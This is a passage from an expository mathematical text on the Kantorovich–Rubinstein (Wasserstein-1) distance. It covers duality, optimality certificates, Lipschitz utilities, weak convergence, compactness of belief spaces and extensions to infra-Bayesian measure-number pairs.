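The one-function formula fails for the cost |x − y|² on the interval from 0 to 1. The test functions would have to satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|² for all x and y. If we divide the interval between x and y into n equal steps, f changes by at most |x − y|²/n² over each step, and so by at most |x − y|²/n in total. This holds for every n, so f is constant. The formula therefore gives 0 for every pair of distributions, but moving all the probability from 0 to 1 has a transport cost of 1.

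Squared distance violates the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1 add up to only ½. Property 2 of the transform then fails, so we can't merge the two potentials into one function. The two-potential formula still holds. *Duality Results for Kantorovich Problem*, a set of lecture-style notes, proves it for half the squared distance whenever both distributions have finite second moments.

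For the move from 0 to 1 at cost |x − y|², we can take φ(x) = −2x and ψ(y) = 2y − 1. Their sum is 2(y − x) − 1, which never exceeds (y − x)² because (y − x − 1)² ≥ 0. The pair attains the true cost, since μ(φ) + ν(ψ) = 0 + 1 = 1. Because of the constant −1 in ψ, the pair does not have the form f and −f.

For a cost that isn't a metric, the one-function formula on a finite set gives the least cost of moving mass when we may relay it through intermediate points, adding the costs of the legs. With squared distances on the points 0, 1 and 3, moving everything from 0 to 3 costs 9 directly but 1 + 4 = 5 by way of 1, and the formula gives 5. With squared distance on an interval, we can add as many stops as we like, and the cost tends to zero. Rosendal defines the transport norm to allow such relays, then uses the triangle inequality to remove the intermediate points. With a metric cost, relays save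 nothing, so the formula also gives the least cost of direct transport.

### Certificates

Every coupling gives an upper bound on W1, and every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. If a coupling and a function give equal bounds, both are optimal, and anyone can check this without repeating the search that found them.

In the three-point example, μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ν = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) on the outcomes 0, 1 and 3. The independent coupling has an expected distance of 1.5, and the test function f(x) = −min(x, 1) gives −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so W1 lies between 0.3 and 1.5. The function f(x) = −x gives −0.9 + 1.8 = 0.9. The straight plan and the two-hop plan both have an expected distance of 0.9, so W1 = 0.9 and all three are optimal.

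An optimal test function also tells us which routes an optimal plan can use. For any plan γ and 1-Lipschitz f, the gap between the two bounds is

∫ [d(x, y) − (f(x) − f(y))] dγ(x, y).

The bracket is never negative. If the gap is zero, the bracket must be zero wherever the plan moves mass, so f(x) − f(y) = d(x, y) on every route from x to y that the plan uses. For f(x) = −x, f falls by 3 from 0 to 3, by 1 from 0 to 1, and by 2 from 1 to 3, which are exactly the distances. Mass that stays put satisfies the equality trivially. But f rises on any route to the left, so no optimal plan moves mass left. In the independent coupling, mass times distance totals 0.3 over the leftward moves. Each of these moves adds twice its mass times distance to the gap, which accounts for the whole excess of 0.6.

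The same test can show that a plan isn't optimal. When the ground metric is the square root of the distance between numbers, a function f that certifies the two-hop plan would have to fall by 1 from 0 to 1 and by √2 from 1 to 3, about 2.41 in all. But a 1-Lipschitz function can fall by at most √3, about 1.73, between 0 and 3, so no test function can certify the two-hop plan, and it isn't optimal.

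On a line, we can write down an optimal f. Integrating by parts gives

μ(f) − ν(f) = −∫ f′(t) [F_μ(t) − F_ν(t)] dt,

where F_μ and F_ν are the cumulative distribution functions. The slope f′ must lie between −1 and 1, so the best choice is −1 where F_μ is larger and +1 where F_ν is larger. The result is the area between the two curves, as before. An optimal f can zigzag. Take the distribution that puts 0.2 on each even number from 0 to 8, and compare it with the uniform distribution on 0 to 9. The function that is 1 at even numbers and 0 at odd ones has expected values 1 and 0.5, which certifies the distance of 0.5.

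Lower bounds are especially useful when we can't search over couplings. Thickstun's example is the Wasserstein GAN, a machine-learning method that trains a generator to produce data, such as images, whose distribution is close to that of real data. Finding the best coupling is intractable, so a second neural network serves as f. If that network is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between its expected values under the two distributions is a lower bound on W1. But the bound may be far below W1, because a network of fixed size can't represent every 1-Lipschitz function and training may not find the best one it can represent.

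### Disagreement in expected utility

Let f be an agent's utility function. Then μ(f) − ν(f) is how much better the agent's prospects look under belief μ than under belief ν. By duality, W1 is the largest such difference over all agents with 1-Lipschitz utilities. In the three-point example, an agent with utility f(x) = x expects 0.9 under μ and 1.8 under ν, while an agent with utility f(x) = min(x, 1) expects 0.5 and 0.8. No 1-Lipschitz utility gives a difference greater than 0.9. If the utility is Lipschitz with constant L, the difference is at most L times W1.

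The duality theorem also limits how much an agent can lose by acting on the wrong belief. Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff under μ when ν is correct, and each action's payoff is a 1-Lipschitz function of the outcome. The agent misjudges the expected payoffs of the chosen action and the truly best action by at most W1(μ, ν) each, so it loses at most 2·W1(μ, ν) in expected payoff.

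Rosendal interprets the same formula commercially. A manufacturer generates electricity at windmills and uses it at distant factories, and d(x, y) is the cost of transmitting a unit from x to y. A utility company offers to buy the output at the windmills and sell the same amount at the factories, at local prices that never differ by more than the transmission cost. Accepting the offer can't leave the manufacturer worse off than transmitting the electricity itself. By duality, the utility company can choose prices that capture the entire cost of the cheapest transmission plan, so the manufacturer saves nothing. In the three-point example, the utility company can do this by setting a price of x at location x, since it earns 0.9 by buying 0.3 units at location 0 and selling them at location 3.

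Duality also gives shorter proofs of two facts already met about W1. Shared probability can stay in place, because μ(f) − ν(f) depends only on the difference μ − ν. The triangle inequality holds because μ(f) − ν(f) is the sum of μ(f) − ρ(f) and ρ(f) − ν(f), which are at most W1(μ, ρ) and W1(ρ, ν) respectively.

### Which preferences have Lipschitz utilities

The utility reading depends on the assumption that utilities are Lipschitz. Ok and Weaver work out what this assumption means for an agent's choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over prizes.

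The classical starting point is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The modern version applies to an agent who can compare any two lotteries, whose preferences are transitive and continuous under weak convergence, and whose ranking of two lotteries doesn't change when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Such an agent maximises the expected value of some bounded, continuous utility function, which can be arbitrarily steep. The theorem excludes agents who are risk averse over all gains and losses of money, because a concave function on the whole real line is unbounded unless it is constant.

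Ok and Weaver replace the continuity condition with one that uses W1. Suppose the agent does not consider lottery q at least as good as lottery p. Now replace a fraction λ of q with another lottery q′, and the same fraction of p with p′. The condition is that there is a number K > 0, depending only on p and q, such that the original judgement survives whenever

λ < K / (K + W1(p′, q′)).

With K = 1 and replacements at distance 1, the judgement still holds whenever less than half is replaced. At distance 9, it still holds whenever less than a tenth is replaced.

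Duality explains the form of this bound. Suppose the agent has a 1-Lipschitz utility and the expected utility of p exceeds that of q by K. After the replacement, (1 − λ)K of this difference remains, and the p′ and q′ components can reduce it by at most λ·W1(p′, q′). The difference stays positive if (1 − λ)K exceeds λ·W1(p′, q′), which is the inequality above.

The paper's main theorem is that an agent satisfies both this condition and the mixing condition exactly when it has a family of Lipschitz utilities and considers p at least as good as q if p's expected utility is at least q's for every utility in the family. If the agent can compare any two lotteries, a single utility suffices. We can rescale all the utilities to be 1-Lipschitz without changing any preference. The prizes can come from any separable metric space, and the utilities may be unbounded, but the lotteries must have finite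 expected distance from a fixed prize. To get from preferences to utilities, the proof uses another form of duality. If we measure differences between lotteries by W1, every continuous linear function of those differences is given by integrating some Lipschitz function against them.

The condition is weaker than it may look. Ok and Weaver show that it holds for first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks p at least as high as q if, for every threshold, p gives at least as high a chance of exceeding it as q does. The test for exceeding a threshold is discontinuous, but we can replace it with a family of ever steeper ramps, each of which is Lipschitz.

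An agent who cares only about whether the outcome reaches a threshold does violate the condition. Suppose the utility is 1 if the outcome is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Let p give 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let q always give 0, so the agent prefers p. If we replace 90% of q with certainty of 1, and 90% of p with certainty of a number just below 1, the agent prefers the modified q, with expected utility 0.9 against 0.05. This holds however close the two replacements are. For any K, the bound on λ approaches 1 as W1(p′, q′) approaches 0, so no K can satisfy the condition.

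The theorem identifies the agents for whom W1 bounds disagreement, but gives no evidence that actual agents are among them. Ok and Weaver acknowledge that nobody can test a continuity-type axiom in real life. Changing the ground metric sometimes makes a utility Lipschitz when it wasn't before. The utility √x, a standard model of risk aversion, is too steep near 0 to be Lipschitz in the ordinary distance, but it is 1-Lipschitz if the ground metric is √|x − y|. No ground metric that keeps nearby numbers close can make the threshold utility Lipschitz.

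### The bounded KR distance

The bounded KR distance is the supremum of μ(f) − ν(f) over functions f that are 1-Lipschitz and take values in [−1, 1]. The bound on f matters when μ and ν have different total mass, because otherwise adding a constant to f could make the difference arbitrarily large. Infra-Bayesian texts call this distance the KR-metric. *lbit proofs 6 propositions 39 47*, a collection of infra-Bayesian proofs, uses the same test functions to compare measures paired with a number.

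In the three-point example, μ(f) − ν(f) = 0.3 (f(0) − f(3)). A 1-Lipschitz function can fall by 3 between 0 and 3, but one with values in [−1, 1] can fall by at most 2. The bounded KR distance is therefore 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the function with values 1, 0 and −1 at the three points attains it.

If no two outcomes are more than 2 apart, the bounded KR distance equals W1. A 1-Lipschitz function then varies by at most 2, so we can add a constant to bring its values into [−1, 1] without changing μ(f) − ν(f).

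The bounded distance is also a transport cost. Let d₂(x, y) be the smaller of d(x, y) and 2. This is still a metric, and its 1-Lipschitz functions are, up to an added constant, the ones the bounded distance allows. Hur's version of the duality theorem covers any continuous metric cost, so the bounded KR distance is the least cost of moving the probability when no move costs more than 2 per unit. The straight plan then costs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, the same value the test function gives.

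If the largest distance D between outcomes is more than 2, then d is at most D/2 times d₂, so

bounded KR ≤ W1 ≤ (D/2) · bounded KR.

In the example, D = 3 and the upper bound is exact, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. On a compact space, the same sequences therefore converge in both distances. The distances can still differ greatly in size. A belief certain that the value is 0 and a belief certain that it is 1,000 are 1,000 apart in W1 but only 2 apart in the bounded distance.

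### Integral probability metrics

Each of the two distances is the largest difference |μ(f) − ν(f)| over some class of test functions f. The statistician Alfred Müller named such distances integral probability metrics, which include several familiar distances.

| Test functions | Distance | Three-point example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz | W1 | 0.9 |
| 1-Lipschitz, values in [−1, 1] | Bounded KR | 0.6 |
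| Measurable, values in [0, 1] | Total variation | 0.3 |
| 1 up to some threshold, 0 above it | Kolmogorov | 0.3 |

A larger class of test functions gives a distance at least as large. The bounded KR distance uses 1-Lipschitz test functions with values in [−1, 1], so it is at most W1 and at most twice the total variation distance. Maximum mean discrepancy belongs to the same family, and its test functions are smooth functions that depend on the choice of kernel.

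If the class of test functions is too small, different distributions can be at distance zero. With f(x) = x as the only test function, the distance is the difference between the means, so it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean. The 1-Lipschitz functions are enough to tell any two distributions apart. Ok and Weaver show this with the functions max(1 − n·d(x, C), 0), where d(x, C) is the distance from x to a closed set C. Each function is Lipschitz with constant n, and as n grows they approach the function that is 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. If two distributions give all of these functions the same expectations, they give every closed set the same probability and are therefore equal. Dividing each function by n makes it 1-Lipschitz and also puts it in the smaller class used for the bounded KR distance, so that distance also tells any two distributions apart.

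Relative entropy is an f-divergence, not an integral probability metric, because it averages a function of the ratio μ(x)/ν(x). Total variation is the only non-trivial distance in both families, up to constant multiples.

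## Weak convergence on compact spaces, and its failure elsewhere

On a compact space, weak convergence is equivalent to convergence in the KR distance. Both are defined by differences in the expected values of test functions. Weak convergence requires the difference to go to zero for each bounded continuous function, though it may do so at different rates for different functions. Convergence in the KR distance involves only the 1-Lipschitz functions, but the largest difference among all of them must go to zero.

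### What it means to metrize a kind of convergence

A distance D between distributions metrizes weak convergence if D(μₙ, μ) approaches 0 exactly when μₙ converges weakly to μ. Total variation does not metrize weak convergence, because the certainties of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converge weakly to the certainty of 1 while their total variation distance from it does not approach 0.

Tausk (2024), in *Weak∗ Topology for the Space of Finite Measures on a Topological Space*, defines the topology behind weak convergence as the smallest one in which μ(f) varies continuously with μ for every bounded continuous f. A topology specifies which sets are open, and so which sequences converge. In this topology, the point mass at x varies continuously with x. Tausk considers this important in statistics because, if nobody can tell two outcomes apart, being certain of one should be close to being certain of the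 other.

The probability of an event B, by contrast, varies continuously with μ only if B is both open and closed. On the interval from 0 to 1, the only such events are the empty set and the whole interval. So no distance that metrizes weak convergence can guarantee that the probabilities of other events converge. It can still give a guarantee with a margin. For r > 0, let Aʳ be the set of outcomes less than r away from A. The ramp function that equals 1 on A and falls steadily to 0 at distance r is Lipschitz with constant 1/r, so

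μ(A) ≤ ν(Aʳ) + W1(μ, ν)/r.

Suppose two temperature forecasts are 0.01 degrees apart in W1. If one gives a 5% chance of a temperature above 29 degrees, the other gives at most a 6% chance of 30 degrees or more.

### From the KR distance to weak convergence

Suppose that W1(μₙ, μ) approaches 0 on a compact space, and let f be continuous. If f is Lipschitz with constant K, then μₙ(f) is within K·W1(μₙ, μ) of μ(f), and we are done. Otherwise we can replace f with a Lipschitz function that is nearly equal to it everywhere:

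g(x) = min over y of f(y) + K·d(x, y).

This g is Lipschitz with constant K, by the triangle inequality, and it never exceeds f, because we can take y = x. To show that g is close to f, fix ε > 0. A continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous, so there is a single δ > 0 such that f changes by at most ε between any two points less than δ apart. Let M be the difference between the maximum and minimum of f, and let K = M/δ.

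- If y is less than δ away from x, then f(y) + K·d(x, y) ≥ f(x) − ε.
- If y is further away, then K·d(x, y) ≥ M, so f(y) + K·d(x, y) is at least the maximum of f.

Either way, g(x) lies between f(x) − ε and f(x). Now

|μₙ(f) − μ(f)| ≤ |μₙ(f) − μₙ(g)| + |μₙ(g) − μ(g)| + |μ(g) − μ(f)|
≤ ε + K·W1(μₙ, μ) + ε.

For large n the middle term is below ε, so the total is below 3ε. Since ε was arbitrary, μₙ converges weakly to μ.

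A better approximation needs a steeper g, so the guarantee for a non-Lipschitz f is weaker. For f(x) = √x on the interval from 0 to 1, the formula gives g(x) = min(Kx, √x), which is at most 1/(4K) below f. Because g is never above f, only one approximation error counts, and the expected values of √x differ by at most K·W1 + 1/(4K). This bound is smallest when K = 1/(2√W1), where it equals √W1. Certainty of 0 and certainty of t attain it, since they are at distance t and their expected values of √x differ by √t. For example, at distance 0.0001 the expected values can differ by 0.01.

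This proof uses compactness to get uniform continuity, which can fail on the real line. For example, sin(x²) oscillates faster and faster, so no Lipschitz function stays within 0.9 of it everywhere. The result still holds on every separable metric space. If W1(μₙ, μ) approaches 0, the inequality with the margin r implies that the upper limit of μₙ(A) is at most μ(Aʳ) for every closed set A. As r shrinks to 0, μ(Aʳ) falls to μ(A), so the upper limit is at most μ(A). Roda's *Topological Properties of the Wasserstein metrics* proves the portmanteau theorem for separable metric spaces, and by that theorem, this bound for all closed sets is equivalent to weak convergence.

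### From weak convergence to the KR distance

Now suppose that μₙ converges weakly to μ on a compact space. Then μₙ(f) approaches μ(f) for every 1-Lipschitz f. We still have to rule out that for every n some 1-Lipschitz function, perhaps a different one each time, gives a large difference.

1. Fix a base point x₀. Adding a constant to f doesn't affect μₙ(f) − μ(f), so we need only consider 1-Lipschitz functions with f(x₀) = 0. If D is the largest distance in the space, their values lie between −D and D.
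2. Apply the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. It concerns sets of continuous functions on a compact space and measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any point. A closed set of functions is compact under this distance if the functions share a common bound and are equicontinuous, meaning that for each ε a single δ works for all of them. For 1-Lipschitz functions, δ = ε works.
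3. Since the set is compact, we can pick finitely many functions f₁, …, f_m in it such that every other function in the set is within ε of one of them.
4. For every f in the set, |μₙ(f) − μ(f)| is then at most 2ε plus the largest of the m differences |μₙ(fᵢ) − μ(fᵢ)|.
5. By weak convergence, each of these m differences eventually stays below ε. There are finitely many, so from some n on they are all below ε, and W1(μₙ, μ) ≤ 3ε.

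For the interval from 0 to 1, we can construct the finite set by dividing the interval into k equal steps and taking the 2ᵏ zigzag functions that start at 0 and rise or fall with slope 1 on each step. Every 1-Lipschitz function f with f(0) = 0 stays within 1/k of one of these zigzags. To find it, we choose the direction at each step that ends closer to f. With k = 10 there are 1,024 zigzags, and the largest difference in a zigzag's expected value between the two distributions is within 0.2 of W1. The set grows very quickly with dimension. On the unit cube in d dimensions, the logarithm of the number of functions needed for accuracy ε grows like (1/ε)ᵈ.

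Step 2 uses compactness. Ok and Weaver state the same fact in terms of convergence. On a compact space, 1-Lipschitz functions that vanish at a base point converge uniformly if they converge at every point. *An application of approach theory to the relative Hausdorff measure of non-compactness* (Berckmoes, Hellemans and colleagues, 2016) also uses Ascoli's theorem, together with Dini's, in relating W1 to approach theory, which R. Lowen introduced in 1989.

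There is also a proof by couplings, which Roda gives in a more general form. For each n, we choose a best plan from μₙ to μ. Some subsequence of these plans converges weakly to a best plan from μ to itself, which moves nothing and so has zero cost. As in the existence proof for best plans, the costs along the subsequence approach the cost of the limit, which is zero. The same argument applies to any subsequence of the original sequence, so the whole sequence of distances approaches zero.

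### Probability that escapes to infinity

On the real line, the ground distance is unbounded, and weak convergence no longer implies convergence in W1. For example, let

μₙ = (1 − 1/n) δ₀ + (1/n) δₙ.

Let μₙ put probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on n. If |f| never exceeds M, then μₙ(f) differs from f(0) by |f(n) − f(0)|/n, which is at most 2M/n, so μₙ converges weakly to δ₀. But turning μₙ into δ₀ means moving probability 1/n over a distance of n, so W1(μₙ, δ₀) = 1 for every n. An agent whose utility equals the outcome has expected utility 1 under every μₙ and 0 under the limit.

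How W1 behaves depends on how fast the rare event moves away. If we put the probability 1/n at √n instead of n, W1 is 1/√n and shrinks to zero. If we put it at n², W1 is n and grows without bound. All three sequences converge to δ₀ both weakly and in total variation, where the distance is 1/n each time.

W1 can even be infinite. Suppose a lottery pays 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, as in the St Petersburg paradox. Each prize adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the lottery is infinitely far from a certain payoff of 0. If we replace every prize after the K-th with 0, the resulting lotteries converge weakly to the original as K grows, but each is infinitely far from it. Ok and Weaver use a similar construction to show that every belief has a finite expected distance from a fixed point only if the space is bounded.

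The failure comes from unbounded distances, although the proof assumed compactness, which is stronger than boundedness. For example, infinitely many outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, with distance 1 between any two, form a bounded space that isn't compact. No finite list of test functions comes close to all the others, so the proof doesn't apply. But W1 equals total variation on this space, and weak convergence on a countable set of isolated points implies convergence in total variation, so it also implies convergence in W1.

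Other problems arise on less regular spaces. Janson (2020) warns of difficulties with measurability if the space isn't separable, and with the existence of couplings if it isn't complete. (A space is complete if every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to each other has a limit in it.)

### Two repairs

One repair is to use the bounded KR distance, whose test functions must also take values in [−1, 1]. In the escaping example it equals 2/n for n ≥ 2, so it goes to zero as it should. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, cite Richard Dudley's theorem that the closely related bounded Lipschitz metric metrizes weak convergence. That metric uses test functions whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1. Halving any test function for the bounded KR distance meets this condition, so the two distances differ by at most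 a factor of 2. The theorem holds for probability distributions but not for all signed measures.

However, the bounded distance doesn't control unbounded payoffs. For n = 1,000, the bounded distance between μₙ and δ₀ is 0.002, but their expected outcomes still differ by 1.

The other repair keeps W1 and adds a condition on the first moment, which is the expected distance from a fixed point x₀. Panaretos and Zemel state that W1(μₙ, μ) approaches 0 exactly when μₙ converges weakly to μ and the first moment of μₙ converges to that of μ. In the escaping example, the first moment is 1 for every μₙ and 0 for the limit.

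We can derive this from the bounded version. Choose R ≥ 1, and let f be a 1-Lipschitz function with f(x₀) = 0. Clamp f so that values above R become R and values below −R become −R. The clamped function, divided by R, is an allowed test function for the bounded KR distance. Clamping changes f(x) by at most e(x) = max(d(x, x₀) − R, 0), so

W1(μₙ, μ) ≤ R · bounded KR(μₙ, μ) + μₙ(e) + μ(e).

For fixed R, the first term tends to zero by weak convergence. The function e is d(x, x₀) − min(d(x, x₀), R). The expected value of d(x, x₀) converges by assumption, and that of min(d(x, x₀), R) converges because it is bounded and continuous, so μₙ(e) converges to μ(e). Since μ has a finite first moment, choosing R large enough makes μ(e) arbitrarily small. Conversely, convergence in W1 implies that the first moments converge, because d(x, x₀) is a 1-Lipschitz function of x.

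Ok and Weaver use an equivalent condition called uniform integrability. It requires that outcomes more than R away from x₀ contribute little to the expected distance when R is large, with the same R working for every μₙ. The escaping example fails this condition because, however large R is, these outcomes contribute 1 for every n above R.

The moment condition often holds in practice. According to Panaretos and Zemel, the empirical distribution of n independent samples from μ converges to μ in W1 with probability 1 exactly when μ has a finite first moment. They also note that the rescaled sums in the central limit theorem have the same variance as their normal limit. Since the second moments match, the convergence also holds in the Wasserstein-2 distance, and hence in W1, which is never larger. For example, the rescaled number of heads in n coin tosses approaches the normal distribution in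 W1, though not in total variation.

### The space of beliefs is compact

If X is compact, the set of all probability distributions on X is a compact metric space under W1. Every sequence of distributions on X has a weakly convergent subsequence, as we used in proving that best plans exist. By the metrization theorem, that subsequence also converges in W1.

To find the subsequence, we start with a list of continuous functions f₁, f₂, … that come uniformly close to every continuous function on X, which exists because X is compact. The numbers μₙ(f₁) are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence. We choose a further subsequence along which μₙ(f₂) also converges, and continue down the list. We then take the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on. Along this new sequence, the expected value of every fᵢ converges, and therefore so does that of every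 continuous f. The limits are linear in f, non-negative when f is, and equal to 1 when f is the constant 1. They are therefore the expected values under some probability distribution, by the Riesz representation theorem, and this distribution is the weak limit of the subsequence.

Compactness matters for existence proofs because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum and minimum. On a compact space, the expected value μ(f) of any continuous utility f is continuous in μ, so every non-empty closed set of beliefs contains one with the lowest expected utility. Infra-Bayesian agents judge a policy by its worst case over a credal set, so this result ensures that some belief in the set attains that worst case.

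On the real line, there may be no belief that minimizes the expected payoff. If the payoff is 1/(1 + x²) and all beliefs are allowed, certainty of n gives an expected payoff of 1/(1 + n²), so the greatest lower bound is 0, but every belief has a positive expected payoff. The bounded KR distance restores the metrization theorem but not compactness. Certainties of 2, 4, 6, … are all at distance 2 from each other, so no subsequence converges.

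We can often restore compactness by restricting the beliefs. By Prokhorov's theorem, on a complete separable space every sequence in a set of beliefs has a weakly convergent subsequence exactly when the set is tight. A set is tight if for every ε > 0 some compact set of outcomes has probability at least 1 − ε under every belief in the set. Compactness in W1 also requires uniform integrability, since the escaping beliefs are tight but have no subsequence that converges in W1. On the real line, the beliefs under which x² has expected value at most C satisfy both conditions, because outcomes farther than R from 0 have probability at most C/R² and contribute at most C/R to the expected distance from 0. The set of these beliefs is also closed in W1, so it is compact in W1.

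### Same topology, different distances

Weak convergence depends on the ground metric only through which functions are continuous. Two ground metrics with the same topology have the same continuous functions, so on a compact space they give the same convergent sequences of beliefs in W1. They can still disagree about which of two beliefs is closer to a third, for example when the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1.

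| Belief, compared with certainty of 0 | W1, ground metric \|x − y\| | W1, ground metric √\|x − y\| |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 10% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The rates of convergence also differ. The distance between a belief certain of the value 1/n and one certain of 0 is 1/n under the ordinary metric and 1/√n under its square root, so getting within 0.01 takes n = 100 in the first case and n = 10,000 in the second. A claim that a learner's belief is within 0.01 of the truth therefore means little unless we know the ground metric.

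For these two metrics, a bound on one distance gives a bound on the other. If W is the distance under |x − y| and W′ the distance under √|x − y|, then W ≤ W′ ≤ √W. The lower bound holds because a number between 0 and 1 is at most its square root. The upper bound holds because the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

On a space that isn't compact, two metrics can have the same topology but different convergent sequences of beliefs in W1. The lecture notes *Convergence of Probability Measures* give the example of the distance |arctan x − arctan y| on the real line, which has the same topology as |x − y|. Under this metric, the escaping beliefs μₙ are at distance arctan(n)/n from δ₀. Since arctan is bounded, this is less than 1.6/n, so μₙ converges to δ₀. Under |x − y| the distance was always 1.

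The arctan distance makes the real line incomplete, because the points 1, 2, 3, … get arbitrarily close together without approaching any real number. The certainties of 1, 2, 3, … also get arbitrarily close together in W1 without approaching any belief. Janson notes that we can relax the assumption of completeness if some equivalent metric is complete, as |x − y| is here.

### How W1 compares with neighbouring distances

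The Lévy–Prokhorov distance between μ and ν is the smallest ε (strictly, the infimum) such that μ(A) ≤ ν(Aᵋ) + ε for every event A, where Aᵋ again contains the outcomes less than ε away from A. Equivalently, it is the smallest ε for which, under some coupling, the two outcomes are more than ε apart with probability at most ε. It metrizes weak convergence on every separable metric space, though Roda remarks that it isn't easy to compute.

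The table compares four measures for beliefs about a number between 0 and 100. The relative entropy is of the first belief with respect to the second. The striped belief in the last row comes from dividing the range into 1,250 equal cells and spreading the probability evenly over the middle half of each.

| Beliefs | Total variation | Relative entropy | Lévy–Prokhorov | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
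| Certainty of 0; certainty of 0.01 | 1 | infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Certainty of 0; 1% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Striped; uniform | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If D is the largest distance between outcomes, W1 is at most D times the total variation distance. In the second row, W1 equals this bound, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. In the last row, the bound is 50 but W1 is only 0.01, because half the probability has to move, but only a short distance.

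On an infinite compact space, W1 does not bound the total variation distance between two beliefs. Panaretos and Zemel mention that it does after we add sufficiently smooth noise to both outcomes. For normal noise with standard deviation σ on the real line, the bound is W1/(σ√(2π)). If two beliefs are 0.01 apart in W1 and an agent observes the outcome only through normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations is at most 0.04, so an observation gives the agent little help in telling the beliefs apart.

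For the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, written LP, the inequalities run in both directions:

LP² ≤ W1 ≤ (D + 1)·LP.

The lower bound follows from a coupling that minimizes the expected distance between outcomes, making it equal to W1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the outcomes are more than √W1 apart is at most W1/√W1 = √W1, so LP is at most √W1. The upper bound follows from a coupling that keeps the outcomes within LP of each other except with probability at most LP. The close pairs contribute at most LP to the expected distance and the rest contribute at most D·LP, so W1 is at most (1 + D)·LP.

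Moving a tenth of the probability over a distance of 0.1 gives LP = 0.1 and W1 = 0.01, so W1 can equal the lower bound. In the first row of the table, W1 is also 0.01, but the lower bound is 0.0001 and the upper bound is 1.01. In the second row, W1 is 1, close to the upper bound. LP is the same in both rows because the length of a move no longer matters once it exceeds LP. This is also why LP goes to zero for the escaping beliefs on the real line.

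Relative entropy, written H, bounds W1 through total variation. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(H/2), with H in natural logarithms, so

W1 ≤ D·√(H/2).

For the striped belief this gives 59, while W1 is 0.01. No function of W1 can bound H from above, because H is infinite between any two different certainties, however close they are.

On an unbounded space D is infinite, and Pinsker's inequality gives no bound on W1. The relative entropy of δ₀ with respect to the escaping belief μₙ is −log(1 − 1/n), which goes to zero while W1 stays at 1. But some reference distributions ν satisfy a transport–entropy inequality, W1(μ, ν) ≤ C√H for every μ, where H is the relative entropy of μ with respect to ν. Panaretos and Zemel explain that such a ν must have very light tails. To see why, let A be an event with ν(A) ≥ ½, and let B be the set of outcomes at least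 r away from A. Conditioning ν on an event gives a distribution whose relative entropy with respect to ν is the logarithm of 1 over the event's probability. Turning ν conditioned on A into ν conditioned on B costs at least r, so by the triangle inequality

r ≤ C√(log 2) + C√(log(1/ν(B))).

For large r, the probability of B must therefore fall roughly as fast as exp(−r²/C²). The standard normal distribution satisfies the inequality with C = √2. Shifting its mean by m gives a relative entropy of m²/2 and a W1 of m, so the bound is exact in this case.

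## Measures whose total is not one

Probability distributions have total mass 1, but infra-Bayesian hypotheses also contain measures with other totals. The first version of the theory also used signed measures, which can assign negative mass. The KR distance extends to both kinds of measure, but on signed measures, convergence in the KR distance is no longer equivalent to weak convergence.

### Pairs of a measure and a number

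An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure on the outcomes and b is an amount of utility that the agent gets whatever happens. The value of a payoff f under a pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. The value of f under the hypothesis is the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) over its pairs. A credal set is the special case in which every m has total mass 1 and every b is 0.

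Other totals arise when the agent learns something. Suppose a credal set has two extreme members, which give an event E probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent's utility is 0.5 if E doesn't happen. When E happens, the infra-Bayesian update cuts each distribution down to E, leaving masses of 0.8 and 0.2, whereas a Bayesian would rescale each distribution separately so that E has probability 1. The update converts the rest of each distribution into guaranteed utility b, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the first and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the second. A payoff of 0 now has a worst-case value of 0.1, and a payoff of 1 has a worst-case value of 0.6. To bring these back to 0 and 1, we subtract 0.1 from each b and divide everything by 0.5. This gives one pair with mass 1.6 and b = 0, and another with mass 0.4 and b = 0.6.

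Each member's mass reflects how much probability it assigned to E, and its b term reflects its expected utility from the cases where E fails. Kosoy and Appel keep both so that the policy that ranked best before the observation still ranks best after it.

Kosoy and Appel allowed signed measures for a different reason. They wanted hypotheses with the same worst cases to be the same set. In the first version of the theory, payoffs lay between 0 and 1, and m could be signed as long as b was at least the total negative mass of m. Such a pair never gives a payoff a negative value. For example, (−0.3δₓ, 0.3) gives f the value 0.3(1 − f(x)). Adding this pair to (δₓ, 0) gives (0.7δₓ, 0.3), whose value 0.7f(x) + 0.3 is never below f(x). A hypothesis that contains (δₓ, 0) therefore has the same worst cases with or without (0.7δₓ, 0.3). Kosoy and Appel added every such harmless pair to their hypotheses,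 which required signed measures because adding a non-negative measure to δₓ can't give 0.7δₓ.

To say whether a set of pairs is closed, we need to know when two pairs are close. We can compare the numbers by |b − b′|, but we still need a distance between m and m′.

### Ways to extend the distance

Let σ = m − m′. The KR distance between two distributions is the supremum of σ(f) over 1-Lipschitz f, so it depends only on σ and defines a norm, written ‖σ‖. If m and m′ have different totals, this supremum is infinite, since we can add any constant to f. No transport plan turns m into m′ in this case, because moving mass doesn't change its total.

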